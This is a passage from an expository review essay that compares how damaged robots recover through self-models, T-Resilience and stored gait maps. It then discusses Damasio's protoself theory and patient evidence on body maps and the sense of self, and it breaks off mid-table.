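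Hu and colleagues tested their single-camera model on a robot arm with a bent link, which they 3D-printed to imitate damage from an overload. The real camera images no longer matched the predicted ones, and the team retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm. After retraining, the predictions matched the arm again. The largest set was as big as the original set used for training and validation, so retraining with it saved little data collection.

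Hu and colleagues call this damage recovery, but they measured the match between images. They did not report whether the bent arm could still follow its spiral or avoid obstacles. In Chen and Tan's later comparison, a model with badly placed joint axes still produced good images, which is a reason not to assume that the bent arm could do either task.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot may not need to find out what is broken. T-Resilience, the method that Koos and colleagues introduced, starts from a simulation of the intact robot that engineers wrote by hand, and never corrects it. It learns instead which of the simulation's predictions still hold. Whenever the robot tries a gait c, the program calculates

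T(c) = | F_sim(c) − F_real(c) |

where F_sim is the distance the simulation predicts and F_real is the distance the robot covers. A small T means that the simulation is still right about that gait. From a few such tests, the program learns to estimate T for untried gaits, based on which feet touch the ground at which moments. It then searches for gaits with a large predicted distance and a small estimated T.

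Suppose one leg is broken. A gait that relies on this leg works in the simulation but fails on the floor, so its T is large. A gait that keeps the leg in the air works about equally well in both. The search therefore gradually moves towards gaits that avoid using the broken leg, although the program has no record that the leg is broken.

The test robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera on top, which it used to estimate how far it had walked. The program improved a population of 100 gaits over 1,000 rounds, and after every 40 rounds the robot tried one of them for three seconds. This took 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes, most of it spent computing. A standard gait covered 78 cm in three seconds on the intact robot, but at most 26 cm after any of five kinds of damage, such as two missing legs or one unpowered leg. The gaits that T-Resilience found for the damaged robot covered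 between 30 and 65 cm (medians of five runs).

Koos and colleagues also ran their own version of the 2006 self-modelling method on the same robot, intact and with three of the five kinds of damage. They report that it found no working gait after damage. This slightly overstates the failure, because their figures imply that in one comparison, with an unpowered leg, its median gait covered about 19 cm, though the standard gait went farther with the same damage.

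They give two reasons for self-modelling's poor results. The first is that some of the learned models had the wrong body shape, which more actions and more computing might have fixed. The second is the reality gap, the difference between how a gait works in simulation and on the floor. Self-modelling did badly even on the intact robot, where T-Resilience's gaits covered at least six times the distance. An accurate description of the limbs is not enough if the simulation gets friction and slipping wrong, and T-Resilience has an advantage because it tests for this mismatch.

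This comparison is evidence against the 2006 method as a way to get a legged robot walking again quickly, but weaker evidence against self-modelling in general. The developers of the rival method ran the comparison, with five runs per condition, and a full run of self-modelling needed about 250 minutes on their computers. The learned models from 2019 onwards didn't exist yet.

T-Resilience also worked less well when the damage was severe. After the robot lost a hind leg, about half of the 25 tests made it tip over, and the program ignored those tests. T-Resilience's results here did not differ significantly from those of a simple local search. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the model in such cases before running T-Resilience.

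The method works only if the robot can do the task without the broken part. A six-legged robot has many ways to do this, but the two-segment arm has none, because every position of its hand depends on the forearm. The model of the intact arm is wrong by 8 cm in every posture, so the only remedy is to correct the forearm length in the model.

### A stored map of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on T-Resilience, moved most of the computing to before the damage. Their program simulated millions of behaviours of an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 good gaits in a map. The map sorts gaits by the proportion of time each leg spends on the ground and records each gait's simulated speed.

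After damage, the robot tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest and measures its speed. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that uses all six legs equally, but the robot reaches only 0.05. The program lowers its estimate for this gait and, to a lesser degree, for gaits with similar leg use. It chooses the next gait by weighing both the estimated speed and the uncertainty of that estimate. The robot stops testing when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts for any gait.

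Across four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait. The new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, whereas damage had slowed the standard gait from 0.24 to between 0.03 and 0.05. These figures come from 40 runs for each kind of damage, far more data than there was for the T-Resilience result. When the robot lost its middle left leg, for example, it still had good gaits in the part of the map where that leg did the least.

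The method also worked on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues tested 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, and the arm usually found a way to reach the bin in less than 30 seconds.

*A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) objects that the method depends on gaits computed in advance for one particular six-legged robot and may not cover every situation. The arm experiment partly answers this by showing that the method also works on another kind of robot. But each robot design and each new kind of task needs its own map. When Cully and colleagues tried the same kind of search without a map, it found no working gaits, so much of the method's success depends on preparing the map beforehand.

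### Feeling forces through a damaged wrist

A robot can relearn to walk by trial and error because it can measure its own speed, but it can't fix a sensor that gives wrong readings by choosing another gait. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues make this argument for self-modelling in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (June 2026) and test it on a soft robot wrist.

Six plastic cylinders support the wrist. They are made of an architected material, which gets its mechanical properties from a designed internal structure, in this case a lattice. Motors twist the cylinders to lengthen or shorten them. A camera inside measures how far the wrist has moved or bent, and a learned model uses this to predict the forces and torques on the wrist. Cutting a strut in one of the lattices makes that cylinder less stiff, so the same bend then corresponds to a different force.

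A lattice makes the possible damage easy to list. The team described each cylinder by 54 yes-or-no entries, one for each place where a strut could be cut or a section melted. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders and trained two networks, one to compress the damage list into three numbers and the other to predict forces from those numbers and the cylinder's shape. They then selected 30 representative damage states. After new damage, the program combines the 30 corresponding predictions,

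F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a₃₀F₃₀

and adjusts only the weights a₁ to a₃₀, separately for each cylinder. Neither network needs further training. Fitting the weights for the whole wrist took 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing.

In the practical test, a robot arm used the wrist to slide along a curved surface by feel. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the team burned one cylinder and cut another, the wrist soon lost contact and could not finish. With new model weights, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The method also handled cylinders that the team had cut and glued back together. These were on average about 9% stiffer or softer than before, so the old model was no longer accurate for them.

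This speed depends on the long preparation and on having true forces, which the program needs to fit the weights. These came from a separate force sensor, although the team suggests that lifting a known weight would also work. The wrist's model is only loosely a body self-model, because it predicts forces rather than positions or movements. Its weights also don't identify the damaged strut.

| Robot | Damage or change | New data and time | What the program changes | Result |
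|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Part of one leg missing | 16 actions | Limb sizes in the model | Moves forward again, no speed given |
| Kwiatkowski and Lipson's arm, 2019 | Deformed part | New random movements | Whole network | Picks and places again, no success rate given |
| Chen and colleagues' arm, 2022 | Dead motor, or added stick | 50 examples, about 8 minutes | Whole network | Predicted shape fits again |
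| Hu and colleagues' arm | Bent link | 10 to 10,000 images | Whole network | Predicted images fit again |
| Koos and colleagues' six-legged robot | Five kinds of leg damage | 25 tests, about 20 minutes | Estimate of where the simulation is wrong | 30–65 cm in 3 seconds (78 cm for the standard gait when intact) |
| Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot | Four kinds of leg damage | 8 trials, 66 seconds (medians) | Speed estimates in the map | 0.17–0.24 m/s (0.24 for the standard gait when intact) |
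| Avtges and colleagues' wrist | Cuts, burns and repairs | 60 seconds of data, 4.5 seconds of computing | Weights on 30 predictions | Same contact as before damage |

The stored map has the best results in the table for getting a legged robot moving again. Self-models are more useful when the robot has to do many different things afterwards, because a single corrected model can be used for all of them, or when someone needs to know what to repair. Avtges and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They say that methods that adapt the controller directly get excellent results on well-defined tasks, and they find self-models attractive because general-purpose planning and control software can use them. None of these trials compares a learned model from 2019 or later with a stored map on the same damaged robot, so it is still unclear which is better overall.

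### Recovery with and without a body model

A robot that limps away after losing a leg has not necessarily detected the loss and revised its model of its body. The 2006 robot made something like this revision, but the T-Resilience robot still walked with a model that had six good legs throughout. Someone who saw only the two robots walking could not tell which one had a corrected model.

Both rival methods use a simulation of the intact body, so neither shows that robots can recover without a body model. Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019) went further in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, leaving the controller alone and changing the body. Their simulated robot consists of 140 soft cubes that swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm, with no input from sensors. After cutting off up to four legs or three quarters of the body, they used an evolutionary search to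 find new resting sizes for the remaining cubes. In most tests, this restored more movement than a new rhythm did, and some robots without legs ended up faster than before.

The search needed a simulation of the damaged body, but the robot itself stores only a rhythm and a list of sizes, so it recovers without a model that could predict where its parts are. Almost all the evidence for this comes from simulation, because the team inflated the physical version by hand while it rested on a glass dish and its legs didn't touch the table.

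Abilities beyond the relearned task are better evidence that a robot has a body model. After one measurement with a straight elbow, the two-segment arm's corrected model gives the hand's position in every posture, including ones the arm has not tried since the break. The 2022 arm's software could identify a dead motor. A robot can't make either kind of inference from a map of walking speeds. The map for Cully and colleagues' eight-jointed arm is a borderline case because it lists joint angles by where they put the end of the arm, so it is close to a table of the arm's kinematics.

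Cully and colleagues compare their robot to an injured animal that tries different limps until it finds the one that hurts least, without working out what is wrong with its leg. If a three-legged dog learns to run again this way, its running is not evidence that its brain has updated its map of the body.

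## What does Damasio's protoself map, and how do the other layers build on it?

Damasio introduced the protoself in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), where he tried to explain how a brain comes to have a sense of self. He defined the protoself as "a coherent collection of neural patterns" that map the organism's physical structure.

In this version of the theory, people are not conscious of their protoself. It has no language, perceives nothing and holds no knowledge. In dreamless sleep, a person's brain still tracks blood sugar and breathing, but the person has no sense of being anyone. Damasio calls the protoself a reference point and describes it as spread over several levels of the brain, so that nobody will mistake it for a little observer in one place.

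### Signals from the body

Damasio sorts the signals that travel from the body to the brain into three divisions.

- The internal milieu and visceral division carries information about the chemistry of the blood, the internal organs (viscera), and the smooth muscle in the walls of the gut and blood vessels. It also carries pain.
- The vestibular and musculoskeletal division carries information about the muscles that move the bones, and about the body's position in space.
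- The fine-touch division carries information from sensors in the skin that respond when a person handles an object. The brain uses it to work out the object's texture, shape, weight and temperature.

Picking up a glass of iced water involves all three divisions. Fine touch detects the smoothness of the glass, signals from the muscles indicate how the fingers are bent, and the interior division detects the narrowing of blood vessels in the cold skin.

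The interior division sends signals to the brain by two routes. Some travel along nerves, such as the vagus nerve from the heart, lungs and gut. Others are molecules in the blood that act on the brain directly. A barrier around most of the brain's blood vessels keeps large molecules out, but a few regions lack this barrier, and neurons there respond to what the blood contains. Information about acidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide arrives by both routes.

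Damasio builds the protoself from the first two divisions. He lists its contents as the state of the internal milieu, the viscera, the vestibular system and the musculoskeletal frame. Fine touch is missing, presumably because it mostly gives information about the object being touched. Muscle signals also give some of that information, since the bend of the fingers reflects the shape of the glass as well as the posture of the hand.

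### Which parts of the brain it needs

Damasio requires three groups of structures:

1. Several nuclei, or clusters of neurons, in the brain stem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. On the way up from the body, this is the first place where signals about its overall state come together. The same nuclei help to regulate that state.
2. The hypothalamus, just above the brain stem, and the neighbouring basal forebrain. The hypothalamus keeps a current register of glucose, water, acidity and hormones in the blood, and acts on it to correct imbalances.
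3. The insula, a region of cortex hidden in a deep fold at the side of the brain, together with an area called S2 and part of the inner surface of the parietal lobe. In the right hemisphere, these areas hold the most integrated map of the body's current internal state, along with the unchanging design of the musculoskeletal frame.

The structures that the protoself does not need include the early visual and auditory cortices, the cortex for fine touch, the lower temporal lobe, the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum.

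Damasio gives the visual cortex a part in consciousness because it supplies many of the objects that people are conscious of, but he doesn't include it in the map of the organism. So the sight of one's own arm is an object for the protoself to react to, like the sight of a cup, whereas the feeling that the arm is bent is part of the protoself.

Damasio excludes the cerebellum from the protoself, although precise movement depends on it. On this theory, a person could lose much of their skill at threading a needle or shooting straight and keep the whole protoself. The protoself receives information about the muscles, but it isn't what the brain uses to control them.

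The two lists make the theory testable. Damage to structures on the first list should disturb consciousness, and damage confined to the second should leave it intact. In 1999 Damasio thought the existing evidence allowed only a preliminary check. Even a clear result for the brain stem would be hard to interpret, because nuclei there also keep people awake. A patient who loses consciousness after brain stem damage might have lost the map of the body, wakefulness, or both.

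### How firmly does the interior come first?

Nothing in Damasio's 1999 definition puts the interior ahead of the musculoskeletal frame, which has been in the protoself from the start.

Later in the book, Damasio says he is "tempted to think" that the protoself's components don't all have equal value, and he suspects that the maps of the internal milieu and viscera are the most important. He suggests this while discussing a patient who could not feel her muscles for some minutes but never lost the sense that she existed, and one patient is weak evidence for such a ranking.

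Damasio's more general reasons for this are that signals from the interior never stop under normal conditions, whereas signals from the muscles reach the brain only under most conditions, and that the interior varies less. He thinks a self requires stability.

### Why would a self rest on a map of the body?

Damasio observes that people still take themselves to be the same individual when their opinions, surroundings and moods change. Whatever the brain uses to represent that individual must therefore stay fairly constant while almost everything else the brain represents changes. He argues that the body meets this requirement because it has to stay fairly constant to survive.

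Homeostasis keeps the inside of the body nearly constant. Even an amoeba, which has no brain, corrects its internal chemistry when the water around it changes. Animals with brains do the same through more elaborate mechanisms, so the brain always has a map of something that can vary only within a narrow range. The pH of human arterial blood, for example, normally stays between 7.35 and 7.45.

This constancy comes from the plan by which the body's cells fit together and the target values for their operation. The body keeps these while replacing most of its cells, many of them within a year. Even the target values can drift over a lifetime, so Damasio is cautious about his own comparison of the brain stem and hypothalamus to a vast field of thermostats.

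His second argument is that the brain's body-sensing areas always map the same body, however much that body varies. In the 2003 essay, Damasio asks readers to look up from the page at the room and then back again. Within seconds, the same visual areas map the page, the room and the page again. The body-sensing areas map one body throughout, so he calls them the body's "captive audience". He links this constancy to a person's sense of continuous being.

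Of the two arguments, only the one from a narrow range favours the interior over the limbs. A person can swing an elbow through most of its range in under a second, while a comparable swing in blood chemistry would be fatal. The captive-audience argument applies equally to the limbs, because the nerves from a person's elbow carry signals only from that elbow, however much it moves.

The limbs are also constant in some ways. Damasio and Damasio (2006), in *Minding the body*, divide the brain's body map into an invariant part, which covers the body's components and how they connect, and a variable part, which follows their changes. A forearm keeps its length and its place below the elbow in every posture. On this description, the skeleton could serve as a stable reference even while its joints move.

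Neither argument shows that anything has to feel like a self. A hospital monitor that stays connected to one patient also tracks a single body, and most of its readings stay within a narrow range. Damasio's arguments are better understood as explaining why the body map would be a suitable foundation if the brain builds a self on something. The 2003 essay is fairly explicit about this. It says that the maps evolved to regulate life and that nature may have reused them to ground the self.

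The brain can also change the body it is mapping. When it maps a racing heart, for example, it can send signals that slow the heart, and then map the slower beat. Damasio and Damasio call this circuit the body loop. They contrast it with looking at a painting, which doesn't change the painting.

Damasio also proposes a second circuit, the as-if body loop, in which the brain maps a bodily state before the body enters it, or even if the body never does. For example, the brain might produce the map that goes with fear while the heart is still beating calmly. This would save time and energy. It would also mean that the maps behind the protoself can represent a state the body is not in, although their main function is to track its actual state.

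The evidence for the as-if loop was indirect. The connections it requires exist, and experiments on monkeys had found mirror neurons, cells in movement areas that become active when a monkey watches someone else use a hand or mouth. Damasio and Damasio regard these cells as support for the hypothesis, but the experiments only concerned movements, so they are better evidence that a brain can simulate an action than that it can simulate a racing heart.

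### How a passing car produces a core self

In the 1999 theory, a protoself alone is not enough for consciousness. The core self also requires an object, which can be something in the outside world, a memory or a toothache.

Damasio's example is a person crossing a street who sees a car driving fast towards them. His account can be set out in five steps:

1. Just before the car appears, the protoself maps the pedestrian's body as it is at that moment.
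2. The visual cortex forms an image of the car.
3. The pedestrian's body reacts. The eyes turn together to follow the car, the lenses refocus, the head and neck turn, and fear changes the heart, gut and skin. These reactions alter the protoself.
4. Other brain structures form a second-order map, which represents the protoself before the car, the image of the car, and the protoself afterwards, in that order.
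5. The second-order map produces a feeling of knowing, which is the core self, and strengthens the image of the car so that the pedestrian's attention goes to it.

After step 3, the pedestrian may already be jumping out of the way but does not yet know that a car is coming. Damasio describes step 4 as a story without words. It has two characters, the organism and the object, and a beginning, middle and end.

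The reactions in step 3 also explain why the pedestrian sees the car from a particular point of view. Someone watching from a third-floor window sees the same car, but their eyes and neck move differently and their heart may hardly speed up. The changes in each person's protoself fit only that person's position and situation. Damasio derives ownership and agency from the same reactions. An image that comes with a body's perspective belongs to that body, which can act on the image if it also comes with preparations for moving.

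Damasio argues that perception always involves such bodily reactions. The drug curare paralyses the voluntary muscles but doesn't block the muscles of the heart and gut, so someone who has been given it still has emotional reactions there. Remembered objects also cause these reactions, because the brain stores how the body moved and felt along with how the object looked. Damasio thinks that even plans for movement may be enough to alter the protoself.

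The process repeats with the next object, perhaps another pedestrian's shout, starting from the protoself that the car has altered. Each object triggers a short pulse of core consciousness, and the pulses seem continuous because there is always another object.

Damasio says he is making a best guess about where the second-order map is located. A suitable structure has to receive signals about both the body and the object, represent the order of events, and send back signals that strengthen the object's image. His main candidates are the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of each hemisphere). He gives smaller roles to some prefrontal areas and to the superior colliculi, which help direct the eyes.

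The story is supposed to be about cause and effect, but the map Damasio describes records a sequence. A pedestrian who has just run up a flight of stairs might see a parked car just as their heart begins to pound. The sequence would be the same as with the oncoming car, but the parked car would not have caused the pounding. Damasio doesn't explain how the second-order structures would distinguish the two cases.

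### Memories as objects

The autobiographical self uses the same mechanism, with memories in place of the car. A brain with enough storage keeps records of earlier moments of core consciousness, including where a person grew up, whom they married and what they plan to do next summer. When the brain reactivates one of these records, the memory acts on the protoself as any other object would and produces its own pulse of core self.

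Suppose a tennis player feels a sharp pain in the elbow. The core self provides only the knowledge that the pain is happening to them now. The autobiographical self adds the knowledge that the same elbow hurt three years ago, that tennis was the cause, and that they won't play tomorrow's match. To do this, the brain has to hold the pain and several memories active together, which takes seconds or minutes instead of a fraction of a second. It depends on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it.

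In Damasio's account, the autobiographical self depends on the core self, without which memories would remain in storage and nobody would know them. A core self can exist without an autobiography, and Damasio suspects that a one-year-old has little more than this. In his view, neither layer requires language, and he is willing to credit some apes and dogs with an autobiographical self.

### What changed after 1999

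In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio kept the three layers but revised the lowest one, the protoself. It now consists of maps of the body's interior, maps of the whole organism as an arrangement of head, trunk and limbs, and maps of the sensory portals. A sensory portal is a part of the body that houses a sense organ, such as the eye with its lens, muscles and socket. The map of this portal represents the eye as a body part and leaves out what the eye sees.

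The portals gave a larger role to something already in the 1999 theory, where the pedestrian's eye and neck movements help to create a point of view. But they also brought in new brain areas. According to a passage from the 2010 book that Seba Health reproduces, the interior component is based in the upper brain stem and the insula, and the portal component in the ordinary somatosensory cortices and the frontal eye fields, which help to control eye movements. The frontal eye fields are in the frontal lobe, and Damasio had left out most of that lobe's higher-order areas in 1999.

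The book also gives a better reason than the 1999 patient for treating the limbs as secondary to the body's interior. Maps of the whole organism have to change as a child grows and learns new movements, so Damasio considers them a poor source of the constancy a self needs. The body's internal chemistry, by contrast, stays within much the same limits from infancy to old age.

A larger change is that the protoself produces feelings by itself in Damasio's 2010 account, whereas in 1999 the first feeling arises with the second-order map, after an object has altered an unconscious protoself. Damasio calls the feelings the protoself produces primordial feelings. Tougaw (2013), in *Antonio Damasio, The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind*, quotes his description of them as "connected to nothing but sheer existence". They occur whenever a person is awake, vary along scales such as pleasure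 to pain, and originate in the brain stem rather than the cortex.

The two versions differ on what a pedestrian feels while standing on an empty street. In the 1999 version, they have no feeling of self until there is some object, even a passing thought. In the 2010 version, they already have a simple feeling of being alive, and when a car appears, they also know that something is happening to them. The protoself, the lowest layer, is therefore partly an experience in the later version, whereas before it was only something experience depended on.

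Damasio and Carvalho (2013) suggest that the brain can map the body without feeling anything. They think maps of the body's state may have evolved before feelings did, because the brain detects and corrects many disturbances without any felt experience. When a healthy person stands up, for instance, reflexes adjust the heart and blood vessels to maintain blood pressure, usually without the person noticing. An interior map can therefore help regulate the body without producing a primordial feeling.

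In 2021 Damasio gave the frame a more prominent place. His Nautilus article *I Feel Therefore I Am* describes the self as a mental process "animated by the state of the organism", anchored in the "body frame" of muscles and skeleton, and oriented by senses such as sight and hearing. The interior still seems to come first, despite the word "anchored", since a caption in Nautilus quotes him as saying that the self is "rooted in the body's interior". The three roles also match the three ingredients of 2010. The interior supplies the living state, the frame supplies a structure to place it in, and the sensory portals supply a point of view.

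His latest book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026), focuses almost entirely on the body's interior, chiefly on homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, through which an organism senses how well it is regulating itself. Penguin Random House's summary of the book describes these feelings as the foundation of conscious experience and the source of the first sense of a self. *The Humble Origins of Consciousness* (2026), a Champalimaud Foundation podcast episode with Damasio, presents the view that people are conscious because they feel, rather than feeling because they are conscious.

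In Nautilus' interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that the cerebral cortex provides images of the world, while the brain stem and the interoceptive system provide images of the body's interior, and that consciousness comes from the images of the interior. The word "protoself" appears in neither the interview nor the publisher's summary. Damasio now uses homeostatic feelings to explain much of what he once explained with the protoself and its primordial feelings.

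This is a smaller change than it may seem. Damasio already counted a toothache as an object in 1999, so a state of the body could always be what a person becomes conscious of. The newer accounts drop the emphasis on an encounter with something else, so a person can feel hunger as their own without also perceiving something like a car or a melody.

According to Cooperman's (2026) summary of the book in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, Damasio thinks these feelings must be conscious because people could not act on hunger or cold without feeling them, and would starve or freeze. This seems to conflict with the 2013 view that the brain can correct imbalances without felt experience. The two views are compatible if reflexes handle the corrections that the body can make internally, while feelings are necessary when the whole animal has to do something, such as look for water. But the claim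 that feelings are necessary for such actions needs more argument, because an unfelt signal could presumably also trigger a search for water.

### Does a map of the body explain a subject?

Even a complete map of an organism might not explain why there is someone who has its experiences. The philosopher Caleb Liang makes this point by distinguishing two senses of self. Self-as-object is awareness of oneself as a body among other things in the world, and self-as-subject is the sense that I am the one having this experience. Damasio intends his theory to explain both, but Liang argues that it explains only the first.

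Liang uses an illusion in which people see a virtual body in front of them and come to feel that it is their own. The experiment changes their answer to "Is that body mine?" without testing their answer to "Am I the one who is having this experience?" The brain's map of the whole body may help to explain the first answer, but explaining the second would require a further step. Liang accepts that a body map might be necessary for there to be a subject of experience. He objects that Damasio gives no reason to think it is sufficient, even with a second-order map on top.

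The pedestrian's point of view doesn't supply the missing step. In discussing the same illusion, Liang considers a minimal first-person perspective, a geometrical point from which a scene appears, and notes that even a camera could have one. Damasio's pedestrian also has a pounding heart and muscles ready to jump. But adding these facts to the map only makes it a more detailed description of the body.

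In *Self Comes to Mind*, Damasio proposes that a mind becomes conscious when a self process joins it. In a 2011 review, the philosopher John Searle considered this circular, because the self would already have to be conscious to make the mind conscious. If the self is unconscious, it is unclear why adding one unconscious process to another should produce consciousness.

Damasio anticipated part of this in 1999. He rejects the idea of a homunculus, a little knower in the brain who looks at the images, because that knower would need another knower inside it, and so on without end. In his theory, the core self comes into existence within the wordless story, as the character to whom things are happening, and nobody reads the story. This avoids the endless series but doesn't explain why a brain that represents such a character should also feel like that character.

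Damasio distinguished the problem of how neural patterns become mental images at all, including qualities such as the blueness of the sky, from the problem of how those images come to belong to a self. His hypothesis addresses only the second problem, and he acknowledged an explanatory gap in the first. This is a fair reply to a critic who demands a complete theory of consciousness, but a weaker one to Searle, because the core self is supposed to be a feeling, and feelings fall under the first problem.

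Damasio comes closest to answering Liang in the 2010 book. In a passage that Tougaw reproduces, he describes the self-as-subject as a new layer on top of the self-as-object, with "a continuity and a progression" between them. Primordial feelings make this progression easier to imagine, because the bottom layer already contains some experience. But Damasio then has to explain why the brain stem's map of the body's interior feels like anything, when he and Carvalho say the brain can use such maps without feeling.

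Liang's objection therefore seems right about the subject, but it doesn't count against Damasio's more modest claim that the human sense of self depends on certain maps of the body. The objection would apply equally to a theory that put the limbs first, so it can't help decide whether the body's interior matters more than its frame. Brain damage that removes one map and spares the other is better evidence on that point.

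## What happens to people who lose the map of their limbs or of their interior?

If Damasio is right that the self rests mainly on maps of the body's interior, people who lose the map of their limbs should still feel that they exist, while people who lose the map of their interior should not. If the musculoskeletal frame matters just as much, both losses should damage the sense of self about equally.

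A few people have lost the feeling of their limbs and described what it was like. People who have lost only the map of their interior are much harder to find.

### Ten minutes without a body

Damasio based his 1999 suggestion that the interior matters most on a patient he calls LB. A small stroke had damaged S2 in her right hemisphere, one of the areas he lists for the protoself. She had no lasting loss of feeling or movement, but the scar caused seizures, and during some of them she could not feel the muscles of her limbs and torso.

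The first time this happened, LB was alarmed and pinched her skin and muscles in different places to test herself. At first she felt nothing except her heartbeat. Some feeling came back after several minutes, and she was back to normal in about ten. During another episode, in hospital, a nurse confirmed that LB knew who and where she was. LB told the doctors, "I didn't lose any sense of being, just [lost] my body."

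Damasio thinks the seizure spread from S2 to the neighbouring touch area and briefly shut down the right hemisphere's map of the body. He believes the right hemisphere integrates information from both sides of the body, so the shutdown would affect both. Signals from the heart and other organs could still reach LB's brain stem, her hypothalamus and what was left of her right insula. He presumes that these signals, along with those from the balance organs, maintained her sense of being.

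But LB had not lost every map of her limbs. The touch areas in her left hemisphere still worked, and she could presumably still see her arms and legs. Ten minutes is also a short time, and a sense of self might outlast a brief interruption of the signals it depends on, just as a person who needs oxygen to live can hold their breath for a minute.

Asomatognosia, the feeling that part of one's body has faded from awareness, can last longer than LB's seizures did. In *Asomatognosia*, Saetta, Geissler and colleagues describe a patient who felt this on the left side after surgeons removed a brain tumour. They showed the patient pictures of hands and feet at different angles and asked whether each was left or right. People often solve this task by imagining their own limb in the pictured position. The patient was unusually slow only for left feet, which suggests that the damage affected the ability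 to simulate the foot as well as to feel it. The patient had no other disorder of bodily awareness.

### Ian Waterman's life without proprioception

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, has lived with a loss like LB's since he was 19. A viral infection led to the loss of the thick nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception from below his neck. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, his motor nerves, sense of balance, and pain and temperature fibres remained intact. He was not paralysed, but when he woke after three days he could not sit up or control his limbs.

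Waterman taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be. The clinical neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole met him in the mid-1980s. In OUPblog's *Movement without touch*, Cole recalls that he could hardly believe Waterman's account of his condition, because Waterman had walked to the clinic and was sitting there calmly.

For most people, signals from the elbow show whether a command to bend it has worked. Waterman has to check by eye, much as Li and colleagues' robots depend on a camera. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he has to think about every action, even sitting, and that a head cold can force him to go to bed because he can't move if he can't think clearly. GL, a woman with a similar loss from the mouth down, never regained the ability to walk unaided and gave up trying because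 it demanded too much of her.

Waterman is a better test than LB because his loss is permanent and lies in the nerves, so no seizure was disturbing his brain. It also came on suddenly, so in the first days he had not yet learned to use sight in place of proprioception, but he was aware enough of his own state to find it nightmarish. He seems never to have lost his core self, even when he had almost no control of his body.

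He has not lost every map of his limbs either. He still gets signals from his neck muscles and inner ear, and he can see the rest of his body. The illness cut off the signals that update what Damasio and Damasio call the variable part of the body map. But by then his brain had had 19 years to learn the invariant part, such as how long his arms are and how they join his shoulders. He probably relies on this knowledge when he imagines where his limbs should be.

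Someone who had never had these signals would provide a stricter test. *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception* compares Waterman with KS, who was born without either sense, but it examines how people form and maintain a representation of their body, not whether they have a sense of self.

*The importance of visual control and biomechanics* reports that more recent tests found Waterman's perception of pain and deep touch impaired, although his senses of temperature and muscle fatigue seem intact. Damasio counts pain among the signals from the interior, so Waterman's loss extends beyond the frame to a little of the interior map.

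Some evidence suggests that losing proprioception changes the self without abolishing it. *Movement, touch and talk in Norwegian psychomotor physiotherapy* refers to patients who lost "a certain feeling of self, a sense of integrity and reality" when they lost proprioception. This fits LB's remark that she had lost her body but not her sense of being. The frame may make a self feel solid and physically present, even if people can feel that they exist without it.

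### Movement without a sense of self

A person can also seem to lose the self while the map of the limbs still works. Damasio describes a man with epilepsy who stopped talking in mid-sentence during an appointment and stared at the wall. After a few seconds he picked up a cup of coffee, drank from it, touched a vase, stood up and walked to the door. His face had no expression, and he didn't respond to his name. When the episode ended, he looked perplexed and said, "What?"

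The man's brain must have kept track of his arm for him to drink from the cup. Damasio concludes that he was awake and could attend to objects and find his way around the room, but had no sense of self during those moments. If this is right, a working map of the limbs is not enough for a self. The evidence is indirect, because the man might have had experiences he could not express at the time or remember afterwards.

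### Emily and the mirror

Another of Damasio's patients, Emily, could not recognise any individual face, including her own, her husband's and her children's. The cause was damage on both sides of her brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. When she looked in a mirror, she worked out that the woman had to be her because she had walked up to the mirror herself. She recognised a recording of her own voice immediately.

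To reason like this, Emily already had to know who had walked up to the mirror, so her failure to recognise her face did not affect her more basic sense of self. She also knew what she could not do and found ways around it, identifying people by their gait and finding her car in a car park by checking the number plates. Her daughter had a dark tooth, and when Damasio's team darkened a tooth in photographs of several strangers, Emily said that each young woman was her daughter.

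Damasio contrasts Emily with a patient in a persistent vegetative state, in which people can have their eyes open but show no sign of being conscious. When researchers showed this patient familiar faces, the brain area that Emily had lost became active, much as it does in healthy people. This activity therefore doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness, and Emily's case shows that consciousness doesn't require it.

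Emily could still see the face in the mirror in detail, however, and could judge its age and expression. She had lost only the ability to tell whose face it was. People blind from birth are stronger evidence, because they have a sense of self without ever having seen their bodies. A human self therefore doesn't seem to need a visual map of the body, the kind that camera-based robots learn.

### A patient with almost no insula

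In 1980, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed about 90% of patient R's insular cortex, one of the main maps of the body's interior. None of the insular cortex remains on the right side, where Damasio in 1999 located the most integrated map of the body. The infection also destroyed much of the medial prefrontal cortex and about 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex, the front part of an area that Damasio considered a likely site for the second-order map. R's brain stem, hypothalamus and thalamus are largely intact.

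The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig had proposed that human awareness depends on the insula. To test this and similar proposals, Philippi, Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues gave R a long series of tests when he was 57 (*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, 2012). R has normal intelligence, but the infection also destroyed his hippocampus on both sides, which left him with severe amnesia.

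| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The experimenter secretly put black make-up on R's nose and brought him to a mirror 15 minutes later | He wiped it off and wondered how it had got there |
| R looked for himself in 32 photographs, half of which included him | No mistakes on either of two days |
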